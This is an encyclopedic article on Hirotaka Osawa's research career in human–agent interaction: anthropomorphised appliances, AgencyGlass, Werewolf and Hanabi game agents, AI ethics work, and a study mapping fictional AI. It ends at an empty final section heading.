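# Hirotaka Osawa: career and research in human–agent interaction, AI and science fiction

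## Education and early research at Keio, 2001–2013

Hirotaka Osawa (大澤博隆) is a Japanese engineer who studies how people come to treat robots and AI systems as social partners. He also uses science fiction to think through futures in which such systems are common. Since April 2026 he has been a full professor in the Department of Industrial and Systems Engineering at Keio University, where he earned all three of his degrees.

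Human–agent interaction (HAI) is the study and design of relations between people and social agents, which are robots, on-screen characters or AI programs from which people expect social behaviour. The field includes humanoid robots, conversational AI and video-game characters, because what matters is whether people perceive an "other", however simple the mechanism. *Rewriting Unreasonable Reality into "Your Own World"* (2026), Keio University's profile of Osawa, opens with the example of restaurant robots that bring food to the table, which some diners feel an urge to tell "Good job!" The praise has no practical use, since a robot cannot get tired, but these diners have attributed a human trait to it, which is called anthropomorphism, and now treat it as a social agent rather than a mere tool.

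The name "human–agent interaction" (HAI) and the field's meetings come from Japan. The HAI Symposium has met every year since 2006, and an international conference grew out of it in 2013, according to *I want people to pioneer research*, a Keio University interview with Osawa. He helped to launch the conference. The interviewer also says that HAI research itself originated in Japan, which is fair for the research community but less so for the underlying idea. Osawa's early papers draw heavily on *The Media Equation*, a 1996 book in which Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass collected experiments on people who showed respect and even sympathy towards ordinary desktop computers. Osawa thinks Japan's advantage lay in its early work on communication robots and its culture of fictional characters.

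### Michita Imai and Robovie

Osawa first heard of programming in elementary school, from a friend's older brother, and wanted to make a game like *Super Mario Bros.* In secondary school he joined a programming club and wrote games for his friends. He was introduced to artificial intelligence by a special volume of the computing magazine *bit* on embodiment and computers. He entered Keio's Faculty of Science and Technology in April 2001 and joined two student clubs, one for robotics and one for science fiction. He had known science fiction since childhood and would bring it into his research much later.

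In his third year he had to choose a laboratory, and an older member of the robotics club suggested Michita Imai's. Osawa told Imai that he wanted to work on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Imai advised against it. He said the interesting part of AI begins when people interact with a system and unpredictable things happen, because someone has to design how the system will interpret and respond to them. Osawa recalls wondering what Imai meant.

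Robovie was a humanoid robot that Imai had helped to develop for research on communication. When someone held out their arms and said "Give me a hug", this triggered its sensors and it approached, saying "I love you!" Osawa knew how this worked, but the hug still moved him. He told Keio University that this gap between what he thought and what he felt may have started his work on HAI. He gave this account some twenty years later, but it fits his entry in the university's research database, which gives HAI as his theme from April 2005, the month he began his master's course.

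### Degrees, fellowships and posts

Osawa completed his bachelor's degree in information and computer science in March 2005, his master's in March 2007 and his doctorate in engineering in March 2009. These dates come from Keio University's English database page, *OSAWA Hirotaka*, and match those in the 2026 profile. The university's Japanese page, *大澤 博隆*, lists the bachelor's course as 2021–2025 and the master's as 2025–2027, twenty years too late, although it has the doctorate ending in 2009. His entry in NII's national database of research grants, *Osawa Hirotaka*, mistakenly includes a 2019 robotics paper by Masahiko Osawa (大澤正彦), a different researcher who also wrote with Imai and is now at Nihon University.

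While still a master's student, Osawa took part in Exploratory Youth, a government-funded scheme for young software developers, from July 2006 to March 2007. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) ran the scheme for applicants under 28, paid up to 3 million yen per project and chose 21 projects for the first half of 2006, according to IPA's *2006 年度上期【未踏ユース】「スーパークリエータ」*. (The Osawa among that round's six prize-winning "super creators" is Shohei Osawa.) Hirotaka Osawa's project was titled, roughly, "Development of an attachable anthropomorphic display robot using body image". It aimed to present information, the "display" of the title, through cheap robotic eyes and arms that people could attach to things they already owned.

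Fellowships from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science supported him through his doctorate and until September 2010. His doctoral project combined anthropomorphic interfaces with sensor networks. In his postdoctoral project, he sought an interface that could change its form to suit each user. From September 2009 to March 2010 he worked at the AgeLab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He remained a visiting researcher at Keio until March 2011 and became a research associate there that year. In October 2011 he began a project under PRESTO, a Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) programme that funds individual researchers. The project ran until March 2014, by which time he had moved to the University of Tsukuba.

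### Eyes, arms and a voice

Osawa took robots apart and attached the pieces to appliances such as a printer. In the 2026 profile, he explains that his house was small and a big robot might not fit. When he removed everything without a function, he was left with household appliances that had human features. His IPA project report, *身体イメージを利用した装着型擬人化ディスプレイロボットの開発*, instead cites price. It says that the cheapest humanoid communication robot for the home cost about 1 million yen. Few household products apart from cars and luxury appliances cost that much, and the robots were not useful enough to compete with them.

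The research papers add the argument that Osawa tested, which is that a robot explaining a machine also competes with it for the listener's attention. In *Evaluation of Anthropomorphized Object for Human Object Interaction*, Osawa and Imai (2008) cited a shop trial in which a robot stopped passers-by and drew their attention to product information, but sales did not rise. They also cited a study in which a human-like character in the middle of a screen tended to make people remember less. They reasoned that if the machine itself became the agent, people who paid attention to the speaker would also be paying attention to the machine.

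*Interaction between a Human and an Anthropomorphized Object*, a 2010 book chapter by Osawa and Imai, describes eyes made from liquid-crystal panels weighing 180 grams each and arms 25 centimetres long, with six small motors and a cloth glove over the hand. The parts were light enough to attach to an appliance with hook-and-loop tape. The arms could gesture and point but did not pick anything up, since the appliance already had its own function. To aim the eyes, the software assumed an imaginary eyeball behind each panel and drew the iris where a straight line from the target to the eyeball's centre crossed the panel. A camera located the user's face, and ultrasonic tags gave the positions of the parts.

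Those positions also determined the wording of the instructions. People start to see a head and a stomach on a box once it has eyes and arms, and Osawa ran demonstrations to find out where those regions fall for different placements. His software then converted a programmer's command to push a certain point into a spoken instruction, such as "press my head" or "press my stomach", which was played through the loudspeaker. A washing machine could call its door a "mouth" when asking for laundry. In the demonstrations with an oven and an exercise bike, the eyes turned towards the user while the arms pointed to buttons and lids and showed how to press them.

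### The printer experiment

The first tests compared a refrigerator with eyes at the top, one with eyes at the bottom, and one with only a voice. University students noticed a request more easily when the refrigerator had eyes. Osawa and Imai also report that people were more aware of who was speaking and more inclined to do as the voice asked. Osawa, Mukai and Imai reported a similar effect for objects and areas in which people do not readily sense an agent in *Shadow of the Body generated by Human's Body Parts* (2007). These results did not show whether an appliance with eyes would do better than an ordinary robot standing beside it.

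For that comparison, Osawa and Imai set up an office laser printer, a model few visitors would know from home, in a corner of their laboratory's exhibition at a university festival. Twenty-nine visitors, aged from about 10 to 60, took part. The printer itself, fitted with eyes and arms and with a loudspeaker behind it, explained its functions to 16 of them. Robovie explained them to the other 13. The recorded speech differed only in how it referred to the speaker and the printer. The printer's voice used *boku*, a Japanese word for "I", while Robovie's said "the printer". The script covered nine topics, including the power button, the resolution, how to trace a fault and how to print on the back of used paper. It also included occasional requests for the visitor to operate the printer.

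Afterwards the visitors wrote down every function they could remember. Those who had listened to the printer listed 2.3 on average, compared with 1.3 for those who had listened to Robovie, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.029, Welch's t-test). Eye-tracking gave usable data for 11 people in each group. Visitors looked at the printer 85% of the time when it talked and 42% of the time when Robovie did. Eight of the 11 in the Robovie group looked at the robot more than at the printer. When Robovie pointed, they glanced at the printer and went straight back to the robot. One visitor behaved like a customer with a shop assistant, watching the printer and sometimes looking up to nod, but Osawa and Imai note that this was rare.

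The recall result is stronger evidence than the gaze result. Because the eyes were fixed to the printer, a visitor who stared at them and ignored every button still counted as looking at the printer. Recall does not have that problem, though the gain was about one item from a nine-topic script. The groups were also small and were split by day of visit, with the printer speaking on 20 October and 22 November and Robovie on 21 October. *Evaluation of Function Explaining from Artifacts using a Direct Anthropomorphization Method*, a 2008 journal article by Osawa, Ohmura and Imai, reports the same comparison and direction of effect, so it should probably not count as a second confirmation.

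In the 2026 profile, Osawa describes the effect in stronger terms, saying that when people hear exactly the same audio, their understanding and empathy change "dramatically" if they feel familiar with the machine. The printer experiment supports a narrower claim. It measured what people remembered, which is not quite what they understood, and it did not measure familiarity. It also did not test a voice-only printer, so the advantage may be due as much to Robovie distracting people as to the eyes and arms helping them. The refrigerator study did include a voice-only machine, and there the eyes made requests easier to notice. Together, the two studies make it plausible that speech works better when it seems to come from the object under discussion, but they do not establish a dramatic gain in understanding.

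### Who liked it, and which parts mattered

In a separate trial at a laboratory booth, Osawa and Imai attached the parts, including eyes and arms, to a small waste bin one day and an exercise bike the next. When the camera had detected a face for four seconds, the device called out a greeting such as "Hello!" and beckoned. The 52 people who returned usable questionnaires rated it on 17 pairs of opposite adjectives. Statistical analysis combined several of these into a "sociability" score, which was high for devices that seemed warm, flexible, quick, showy and wise. Women averaged 0.43 and men −0.38, and respondents aged 10 to 19 gave the lowest scores of any age group. Osawa and Imai suggest that teenagers found the encounter embarrassing, while children under ten pulled the arms and pushed the eyes. They report no significance test for these differences, and answering was voluntary, so the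 pattern is tentative at best. The complaints are more informative, as some visitors did not understand what they were supposed to do. The researchers conceded that a waste bin has no obvious reason to call people over, and concluded that it should speak when it needs rubbish.

Older people were the more promising audience for self-explaining appliances. In *Self-introducing interface for helping user's learning*, Osawa (2017) argues that they have trouble with new functions and that a human helper can make matters worse, because learners worry about being a burden. He also looks back on his six months at MIT, where experiments with older Americans indicated that a self-explaining appliance made people keener to learn its functions and helped explain them, although his summary gives no figures. The work led to a conference paper with three co-authors, *Maintaining learning motivation of older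 people* (Osawa, Orszulak and colleagues, 2010).

The PRESTO project, whose title translates as "Development of interfaces that support human cognitive functions through anthropomorphism", started from the premise that if teenagers and pensioners want a device to have different amounts of face, it helps to know what each part contributes. In the final report, *擬人化を利用した人間の認知機能補助インタフェースの開発*, Osawa explains that earlier researchers had tended to put every social cue into a single robot or on-screen character. He wanted to separate the cues, such as shape, movement and timing, and give each device only those it needed.

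In one test with 16 people, the sense that an agent was present was strongest with both eyes and hands, weaker with eyes alone, weaker still with hands alone, and weakest with neither. Another test used a plain box that could only turn and tilt. Its movements were enough to guide participants through gathering objects, and they could not tell whether a person or a program controlled it. The project also produced the first version of AgencyGlass, glasses that display artificial eyes, which Osawa developed further at Tsukuba.

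His work on timing led him from appliances to game theory. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose over many rounds whether to cooperate or betray each other, and they usually do best together by cooperating. Osawa studied a variant in which they do best by taking turns to betray each other. In simulations, the successful players in this variant developed internal states with more branches, which he took as a sign that the game rewards guessing the other's intentions. JST's evaluator rated the project highly and praised this work in particular. Osawa admitted that he had prioritised new proposals over evaluation experiments and had not tested every condition that makes people see an agent in a machine. The evaluator asked him in future to organise his many separate findings into a system.

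## The University of Tsukuba, 2013–2022: devices, robots and games

Osawa became an assistant professor in the University of Tsukuba's Faculty of Engineering, Information and Systems in 2013 and stayed until he returned to Keio in April 2022. His laboratory based its definition of an agent on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", in which people predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. According to his 2019 Tsukuba profile, an artificial system counts as an agent when its users take this stance towards it, whether or not they realise it.

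By that definition, the talking printer was already an agent, although it had no information about the person in front of it. Osawa told Keio University in 2025 that he had seen anthropomorphism as the key to advancing AI research. To go further, he wanted to study social intelligence, including how an AI system could cooperate with others or betray them. He studied it mainly through games, while continuing to build devices and starting his projects on AI ethics and science fiction.

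### AgencyGlass

After giving appliances human features, Osawa wondered whether he could support people psychologically by "anthropomorphising" people too, according to the Japanese edition of Keio's bulletin. This led to AgencyGlass, the glasses with artificial eyes that he had first built in his PRESTO project. He was thinking of emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for work in which employees have to show feelings they may not have. A flight attendant, for example, has to keep smiling at a customer who complains. Osawa hoped the glasses could show the expected expression for the wearer.

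In the 2014 prototype, motion sensors in the frame tracked the wearer's head movements. The displayed eyes blinked when the wearer nodded, blinked several times when the wearer shook their head, and looked up when the wearer tilted it. If face-recognition software detected someone looking straight at the wearer, the eyes looked back. ISPR's news post *Cyborg glasses save users the need to control emotions* (2014) gives these details and describes a humorous video in which Osawa uses the glasses to appear alert at a meeting. Engadget's *'Wearable eyes' take all the work out of having emotions* (2014) reports that he hoped to relieve the stress of people such as doctors and waiting staff.

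Osawa had presented AgencyGlass by March 2014 in *Emotional Cyborg*, a one-page paper for a conference on human–robot interaction. Keio's bulletin dates AgencyGlass to 2017, which fits a version for visually impaired people that he developed with his students.

The original idea depends on whether other people respond to the displayed eyes as they would to real ones. Goto and Osawa (2016) tested this in *Effect of Substitution Device of Emotional Labor on Task Processing Time*. Ten students sat opposite an experimenter and did arithmetic with coloured numbers on three boards, such as "the blue number on A plus the red number on B". The experimenter's gaze stayed on the student, pointed towards a board or followed the student's gaze. Each student tried all three conditions with the experimenter's real eyes and again with AgencyGlass.

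When the gaze pointed towards a board, the students found the task harder and had more negative feelings with AgencyGlass than with real eyes. They also took about 0.4 seconds longer to answer, but this difference was not statistically significant. Goto and Osawa also report a significant drop in positive feelings, but the statistic they print (t = 1.094, with nine degrees of freedom) is too small to be significant. They concluded that AgencyGlass was worse than human eyes at directing attention, perhaps because the displayed eyes were the wrong size, were in the wrong place and had no eyebrows. They also inferred that the glasses could share attention as human eyes do, because the students' workload and feelings did not differ significantly between AgencyGlass and real eyes when the eyes followed the students' gaze. This inference is weaker, because a test with ten people can easily miss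 a real difference.

The version for visually impaired people also signals the other person's gaze to the wearer. *Development and evaluation of wearable device to support communication by gaze* (Goto, Wang and Osawa, 2017) describes a sensor that tracks the face and gaze of the person opposite. When that person turns to one side, a motor on the same side of the glasses vibrates and the displayed eyes turn that way. The wearer can then turn to follow, and the displayed eyes return to the centre. When the other person looks back, both sides vibrate. In an earlier survey of 20 visually impaired people, 17 liked the idea of receiving information about another person's gaze, and 14 liked the idea of eyes that return eye contact automatically.

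Two sighted men, both aged 23, wore either AgencyGlass or sunglasses they could not see through in the pilot experiment. One gave higher ratings on every question with the vibrations and said they reassured him. The other's ratings barely changed, and he felt more at ease when he could not sense someone looking at him. The sensor was too unreliable to use, so the experimenter operated the device by hand. Because the pilot tested neither the automatic system nor anyone who would need it, it cannot support the Japanese bulletin's statement that AgencyGlass has been proven to make conversation smoother.

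### A robot that recommends books

Osawa's group also placed a robot in a primary school in Tsukuba to help children recommend books to one another. A child typed a book's title and a short introduction into a computer, and the title appeared on a screen. When another child clicked on it, the robot presented the book aloud, with gestures and facial expressions. The children could choose how its face moved and what colour it was, and this was very popular.

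According to Keio University, children who were not fond of books became interested, and the children communicated more with one another. Older pupils also began teaching younger ones to use the robot without being asked. Osawa calls a robot like this a "catalytic agent", because its presence makes people interact more. He thinks such an agent should be slightly less clever than the people around it, since a robot that needs help gives them a reason to help and teach. He has applied the same idea to a learning system, still in development, in which children learn by teaching the agent.

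A 2021 case study of the robot's long-term use, by Kohei Horino and Osawa, won the HAI Symposium's award for the most impressive long paper, according to Keio University's *Awards*. Without a comparison group, a study of this kind cannot separate the robot's effect from that of the book-sharing software, the novelty of a new machine, the researchers' attention or the changes in children's reading habits as they get older. A class that used the same software without the robot would have been a useful comparison. The older pupils' teaching is easier to connect to the robot, because the robot was what they were teaching, though they might have done the same with any new device.

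### AI Wolf

In the party game Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, who know each other, and the rest are villagers. Each night the werewolves eliminate a villager, and each day all surviving players discuss their suspicions and vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win if they remove every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they match the villagers in number. Some villagers have special powers. A seer, for example, can check one player's identity each night, so a werewolf may pretend to be the seer and accuse an innocent player.

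In chess and Go, the whole board is visible, so a program can win without guessing what the other player intends. Werewolf is an imperfect-information game, in which some facts are hidden from players, including who is on their side. A program playing a villager has to decide which claims to believe and persuade others that it is honest. A program playing a werewolf has to tell lies that fit what the other players already know.

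Osawa worked on the AI Wolf project with Fujio Toriumi, Daisuke Katagami, Michimasa Inaba, Kosuke Shinoda and Hitoshi Matsubara. They formed a voluntary group and ran contests between programs. They introduced the project in a January 2015 article, and two years later described the contest as a way to develop game AI through "collective intelligence", using ideas from everyone who entered. The programs communicated through a protocol with a restricted set of statements, so they did not have to process everyday Japanese. In 2019 several of the team and their colleagues won a best-video award at IJCAI, a major AI conference, for a viewer that let people watch the five strongest programs play and try to spot the liar.

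The group's book, whose title translates roughly as *Werewolf Intelligence: AI That Deceives, Sees Through Lies and Persuades*, appeared in August 2016. The Japanese publications database researchmap lists Toriumi, Katagami, Osawa, Inaba, Shinoda and Yoshinobu Kano as its authors. Matsubara is not listed, but he led a related project from 2016 to 2019 on how people think while playing Werewolf.

A restricted protocol makes contests practical, but it leaves out tone of voice and body language. Osawa and his students studied these separately. NII's grant database lists their work on gestures in face-to-face games, non-verbal persuasion in games played by video, and an agent that could play Werewolf in the real world. Beating other programs is also a limited test, since people may lie in ways that no contest entrant has tried.

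### A program that guesses its own cards

Hanabi is a card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. It requires theory of mind, the ability to model other people's beliefs and intentions, which may differ from one's own. In *Estimation of Own State by Opponent's Behavior in Cooperative Game Hanabi* (2015), Osawa argues that the game isolates this ability better than Werewolf does. Players cannot chat or make free promises, so a program does not need to understand language. It must still work out its own state from how others behave, which he compares to the "blind self" in psychology, the part of a person that others can see but the person cannot.

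The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players try to build a stack in each colour in ascending order and score one point for each card they place, up to 25. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. A hint identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or number and uses one of eight shared tokens. Discarding a card restores a token. Three wrong plays end the game. Osawa studied the two-player version, with five cards each, and left out a bonus token that players normally receive for completing a stack.

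His rule-based program plays a card that is certain to fit or, if it has none, discards one that is certain to be useless. If it can do neither, it gives a hint about a card that the partner can play. When the partner has no such card, the program gives a hint about another card at random, or discards one of its own at random if no tokens remain. It uses the information in the partner's hints, but does not infer why the partner chose a particular hint.

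The improved program adds that question at the point where the partner has nothing to play. It proceeds as follows:

1. It lists every hand that it could be holding.
2. It reconstructs the game as it stood before the partner's last move.
3. For each possible hand, it simulates what the partner would have done on seeing those cards.
4. It discards every hand for which the simulated move differs from the real one.
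5. It counts the possible identities of a card in the hands that remain. If the most common identity appears more than 2.5 times as often as the next, the program assumes that it is correct.

Suppose that nobody has started a stack and the partner says that the card on the right is green. The partner's rules favour hints about playable cards, and the only green card that can start a stack is a 1. Most of the hands still possible therefore have a green 1 on the right, so the program plays that card. In Osawa's example from an actual game, the hint was that one card was a 1. The improved program calculated that it was probably the yellow 1 and played it, whereas the rule-based program could not decide. The board printed with this example must contain a mistake, because its yellow stack has already reached 3, so a yellow 1 could not be added.

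Osawa ran 100 simulated games with each strategy:

| Strategy | Mean score out of 25 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| Rule-based | 14.53 | 2.24 |
| Rule-based with self-estimation | 15.85 | 2.26 |
| All hands visible | 24.6 | 1.10 |

Self-estimation added 1.32 points, a statistically significant gain but only about 13% of the gap between the rule-based program and play with all hands visible. The program looked back only one move to save computing time, so a deeper simulation might have gained more. Osawa chose the 2.5 threshold because it scored best in earlier simulations, which may have slightly inflated the result. He also had people play 20 games and reports that the programs' scores were close to the human average, but he does not give that average.

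The method assumes that the partner reasons the same way as the program. This is safe when two copies of a program play together, but a person may give the same hint for a different reason, and the program will then rule out the wrong hands.

### Playing Hanabi with people

In *Increasing Agent's Impression with Estimation of Other's Viewpoint*, Kato and Osawa (2018) tested the method with human partners. People played with two versions of the agent, one with self-estimation and one without, and self-estimation did not raise their scores. However, people had a better impression of the agent when it guessed its cards correctly, and Kato and Osawa found no difference between this impression and that of a human partner. The finding about impressions was useful for studying how people accept agents, but the scores removed the main evidence that self-estimation improves cooperation with people.

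One way to relax the assumption is to look for signs of what the human is thinking. Sato and Osawa (2019), in *Development and evaluation of the game agent to change confidence of estimating*, built an agent that used its partner's thinking time to adjust the weight it gave to its inference from each move, since a long pause suggests that the person is unsure. Neither the score nor the accuracy of the agent's guesses improved significantly. However, people spent less time thinking with this agent, which may mean that they found the game less demanding.

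Osawa now thinks that an agent should suit its partner's personality. He told Keio University in 2025 that AI does better at these games when it adapts to the other player. He also said that people need both bold and cautious agents, and both quick and hesitant ones. His most recent grant for Hanabi research began in 2021 and continued after he moved to Keio.

### Who cites the Hanabi work, and how well AI plays now

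According to Keio's 2026 profile, the Hanabi research made Osawa's name known worldwide, and Meta and DeepMind have cited it. DeepMind did cite it in *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019), a paper with Google Brain that proposed the game as a new test for AI. The paper traces research on Hanabi back to 2015, beginning with Osawa's *Solving hanabi*, which he presented at an AI workshop that January. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by several of the same researchers, also cites Osawa's paper.

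The evidence for Meta is weaker. *The Hanabi Challenge* gives a Facebook email address for Jakob Foerster, one of its lead authors, but he did that work at DeepMind. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020), a prominent paper presenting a Hanabi program from Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta, does not cite Osawa. Another Meta paper may cite him.

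*Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020) credits Osawa with the first Hanabi-playing agents. Goodman (2019), in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*, also describes his study as the first, but notes that it assumes a partner with the same strategy. Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues (2017) found independent support for his central idea in *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents*. They compared several programs, and one that predicted the other players' moves did better than those that did not.

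Specialised programs have since come close to perfect scores with partners whose strategy they know. The program by Lerer and colleagues averaged 24.61 out of 25 in the two-player game and scored perfectly in 75.5% of games. Experienced players guessed that the best humans might do so in 60% to 70%, and Facebook AI (2019) announced that its bot exceeded elite human players. The program updates its beliefs much as Osawa's does, by ruling out situations in which the partner would have moved differently. It also shares the weakness of needing to know the partner's strategy exactly.

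Bard and colleagues found in 2019 that programs that had learned Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves failed to cooperate at all with partners trained separately. Large language models, which have not trained specifically for Hanabi, cope better with new partners. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 of them and found that when different models played together, their score was between the scores that the weaker and stronger models achieved with copies of themselves.

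The best of these models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players and more than 23 for the best specialised programs. Most reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better when the software listed what each card could still be. Without that list, the strongest models could keep track of the game themselves, but not reliably. The models tested, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so newer ones may well score higher. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on Hanabi data and raised its score by up to 156%, to within three points of OpenAI's o4-mini.

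## AI ethics and science fiction, 2016–2024

While he was building devices and game programs at Tsukuba, Osawa also worked with philosophers, social scientists and novelists on how society should receive such machines. In November 2014 he and 13 other researchers formed a workshop group called AIR (Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility) to discuss a society full of AI. According to researchmap, the group included Arisa Ema, who studies science and technology in society, and Reina Saijo, a philosopher who works on robot ethics and gender. Both later wrote several papers with him.

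Osawa's chapter on trust in artificial others appeared in July 2018 in a Japanese book by 17 contributors, whose title translates as *Thinking about Trust: From Leviathan to Artificial Intelligence*. It covers trust in HAI research, a subject that follows from his definition of an agent. People rely on a lift without trusting it as they would a friend, but if they treat a machine as having goals, they may feel let down by it. Osawa had already studied trust experimentally. According to KAKEN, NII's grant database, he and five colleagues reported in 2017 that a huggable communication device maintained the level of trust during a conversation game.

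### The fan-fiction dispute

Fan fiction consists of stories that fans write about characters from existing books, comics or films. In *Clarifying Privacy, Property, and Power*, Ema, Komatani and colleagues (2019) analysed a dispute over a research paper that had used such stories from the web to develop a way of finding and filtering sexual expressions. The research had provoked an outcry online. The analysis had 11 authors, including Osawa, and appeared in the engineering journal *Proceedings of the IEEE*. Osawa was also first author of a conference paper on the same case, *It's Public, and also Private* (Osawa, Ema and colleagues, 2018).

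The researchers wanted to use publicly readable text because it offers an easy way to study human activity. The writers had posted their stories for other readers and may not have known about or agreed to any other use. Ema and colleagues describe them as a vulnerable community with a weak legal position, probably because fan fiction tends to borrow characters that other people own. A writer who complains that researchers copied her text risks drawing attention to her own use of borrowed characters.

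Specialists in engineering, law and ethics debated whether the purpose of the research was acceptable and how to build ethical values into such systems. Ema and colleagues concluded that the researchers had infringed the community's rights without realising it, even though the stories were public. They wanted their analysis to change the instructions for authors submitting papers. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's notes for conference authors ask them to respect privacy and anonymise personal details, but the notes are undated and do not mention the case, so the analysis may not have influenced them.

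The case is a good argument against treating public availability as permission, but asking every writer for consent would rule out many large studies of online text. Osawa continued to work on such questions in a 2018–2020 project on guidelines for internet research under Takushi Otani, a co-author of both papers.

### Working with novelists

In November 2016, Hayakawa published an anthology of science fiction about AI whose title translates as *Can AI and Humanity Coexist?* The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence took part, along with five novelists (Satoshi Hase, Ko Hayase, Taiyo Fujii, Ryo Yoshigami and Takashi Kurata) and five researchers, including Ema and Osawa. KAKEN lists a researcher after each novelist, so the book probably paired each novelist with a researcher, and Yoshigami with Osawa.

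According to Keio University, long contact with novelists convinced Osawa that their work could supply new ideas for social agents. An agent designed to help people may cause problems once it is in use, and he came to think science-fiction authors had explored those problems most thoroughly. He also values science fiction because the invented world drives the story more than the characters do, which lets authors run thought experiments without having to depict people as they are today.

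Science fiction has been one of Osawa's official research themes since April 2018. Osawa, Hase and colleagues (2018) presented a report on using science fiction to examine possible futures for AI. The group also included Saijo, the science-fiction researcher Dohjin Miyamoto, the engineer Kentaro Fukuchi and the game-AI specialist Youichiro Miyake. In 2019 Osawa and Miyake co-wrote two articles for the AI society's magazine, one about Analyzer, the robot in the anime *Space Battleship Yamato 2202*.

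In their main study, *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022), the same six people acknowledged that fiction is difficult to use as evidence. Fiction writers aim to entertain, and a robot that runs out of control makes a good plot whether or not it is likely. Borrowing from old stories can also carry over their prejudices. The study cites Jennifer Robertson, who found that the Japanese government's vision of a future with robots tended to repeat sexist images from classic science fiction. The researchers therefore used stories as evidence of how people imagine AI and might react to it, not as predictions.

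### A map of fictional AI

To choose the material, the researchers held online discussions with 15 members of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan, which also admits critics, translators and editors. They selected six critics and one writer, whose specialities included foreign novels, comics and drama. A keyword search would not have worked, because many of the older stories predate the term "artificial intelligence".

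They looked for three kinds of story. The first is about alien forms of intelligence, such as the swarm of tiny machines in Greg Egan's "Steve Fever". The second is about social life with machines, as in Shinichi Hoshi's "Bokko-chan", whose robot parrots what people say. The third is about machines that extend human abilities, such as the combat aircraft in Chohei Kanbayashi's *Yukikaze*. The experts were to cover different periods and media, favour influential or unusual works, and choose the original where several AI systems were alike.

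They collected 115 fictional systems. The earliest was a human cyborg in a 1912 story by Jaroslav Hašek, and the latest was Girl M, an AI controlled by slime mould, from a 2019 story by Katsuie Shibata. Two experts then rated the systems on a five-point scale from 0 to 1. An animal-shaped system, for example, scored 0.25 for human shape. The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

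The nine main ratings covered:

- friendliness;
- generality, or how many kinds of task the system could do;
- consciousness;
- language ability;
- learning ability;
- connection to a network;
- physical presence;
- human shape;
- "crowd", or how far the system consisted of many units acting together.

The researchers first used cluster analysis, which groups items with similar ratings. The method they chose starts with every system on its own and repeatedly merges the two groups that can be joined with the least increase in internal variation. They stopped at four groups:

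| Type | Systems | Typical features | Example | Most common task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 18 | Inflexible, with little language, learning or consciousness | Robot Mother in Maurice Hugi's "The Mechanical Mice" | None given; tasks range from babysitting to weapons |
| Human | 46 | Human-shaped, conscious and fluent | Atom in Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy* | Housework |
| Buddy | 26 | Conscious, but usually shaped like a vehicle or tool | HAL 9000 in Arthur C. Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* | Military work |
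| Infrastructure | 25 | Networked, versatile and often less physical | Skynet in James Cameron's *The Terminator* | Running facilities |

"Buddy" systems work alongside people but are not necessarily kind to them. HAL, for example, kills members of its crew. Buddies had the lowest average friendliness of the four types, at 0.56. Infrastructure systems averaged 0.82, even though they include Skynet, which tries to exterminate humanity. The differences in friendliness between the types were not statistically significant.

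The researchers then mapped the systems using principal component analysis, which replaces many ratings with a few axes, each a weighted combination of the originals. The first axis captures as much of the variation between systems as possible, and the next captures as much as possible of what remains. The researchers named the first axis "intelligence" and the second "humanity", meaning familiarity with human society. Language ability, consciousness and a human shape raised a system's score on both axes. Learning, generality and network connections raised its intelligence score but lowered its humanity score, while a physical body lowered intelligence and raised humanity.

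Based on the map, Osawa and colleagues suggest that researchers explaining an AI system to the public should emphasise its language ability more than its versatility, and take extra care with systems made of many small units, which people find hard to imagine as intelligent. They also advise against comparing real AI with human and machine types, which they regard as stereotypes. A story about a buddy can help people think about how a driver and a self-driving car should share decisions. For AI that runs services across society, they recommend Hase's novel *Beatless*, in which a humanoid called Lacia is the interface to a networked AI and people argue over who is responsible for its decisions.

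The advice is sensible, but the data give it only limited support because the ratings describe fictional characters and nobody asked the public how they would react to a real system. Hase co-authored the study, so it is no surprise that his novel is the recommended example, though the novel does fit the point.

The selection also limits the conclusions. The experts sought variety and left out characters similar to ones they already had, so the 46 human-type systems out of 115 do not show that 40% of fictional AI is humanlike. All seven experts lived in Japan. Of the 115 systems, 107 came from works first published in Japan or the United States, and 93 first appeared in novels but only seven in films. Two raters agreed closely, which shows that they used the scales consistently, but readers elsewhere might judge the same characters differently. The researchers acknowledge the cultural bias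 and planned to collect ratings from the public and from other countries.

The map's two axes account for only 43.3% of the variation. It is also unclear how many features the researchers used to form the groups. The abstract mentions nine, but according to the methods section, the clustering used 11, adding the system's independence and the number of people who made it. The discrepancy probably made little difference, since the four types have similar averages on both extra features.

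The historical pattern is more persuasive. None of the infrastructure systems predates 1970, when Hoshi imagined an AI spread through the telephone network in *Voice Net*. In the study's table, they make up 14 of the 74 systems dated 1946–1995 and 11 of the 29 from later years, although the text of the study divides the works between these periods differently. Such systems could hardly have been common before computers and networks existed, and their growing share suggests that writers' ideas of AI follow the technology around them. In its profile of Osawa, Keio University calls two of the four types "underrepresented", apparently buddies and infrastructure, but both outnumber the machine type in this collection.

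### Science-fiction prototyping

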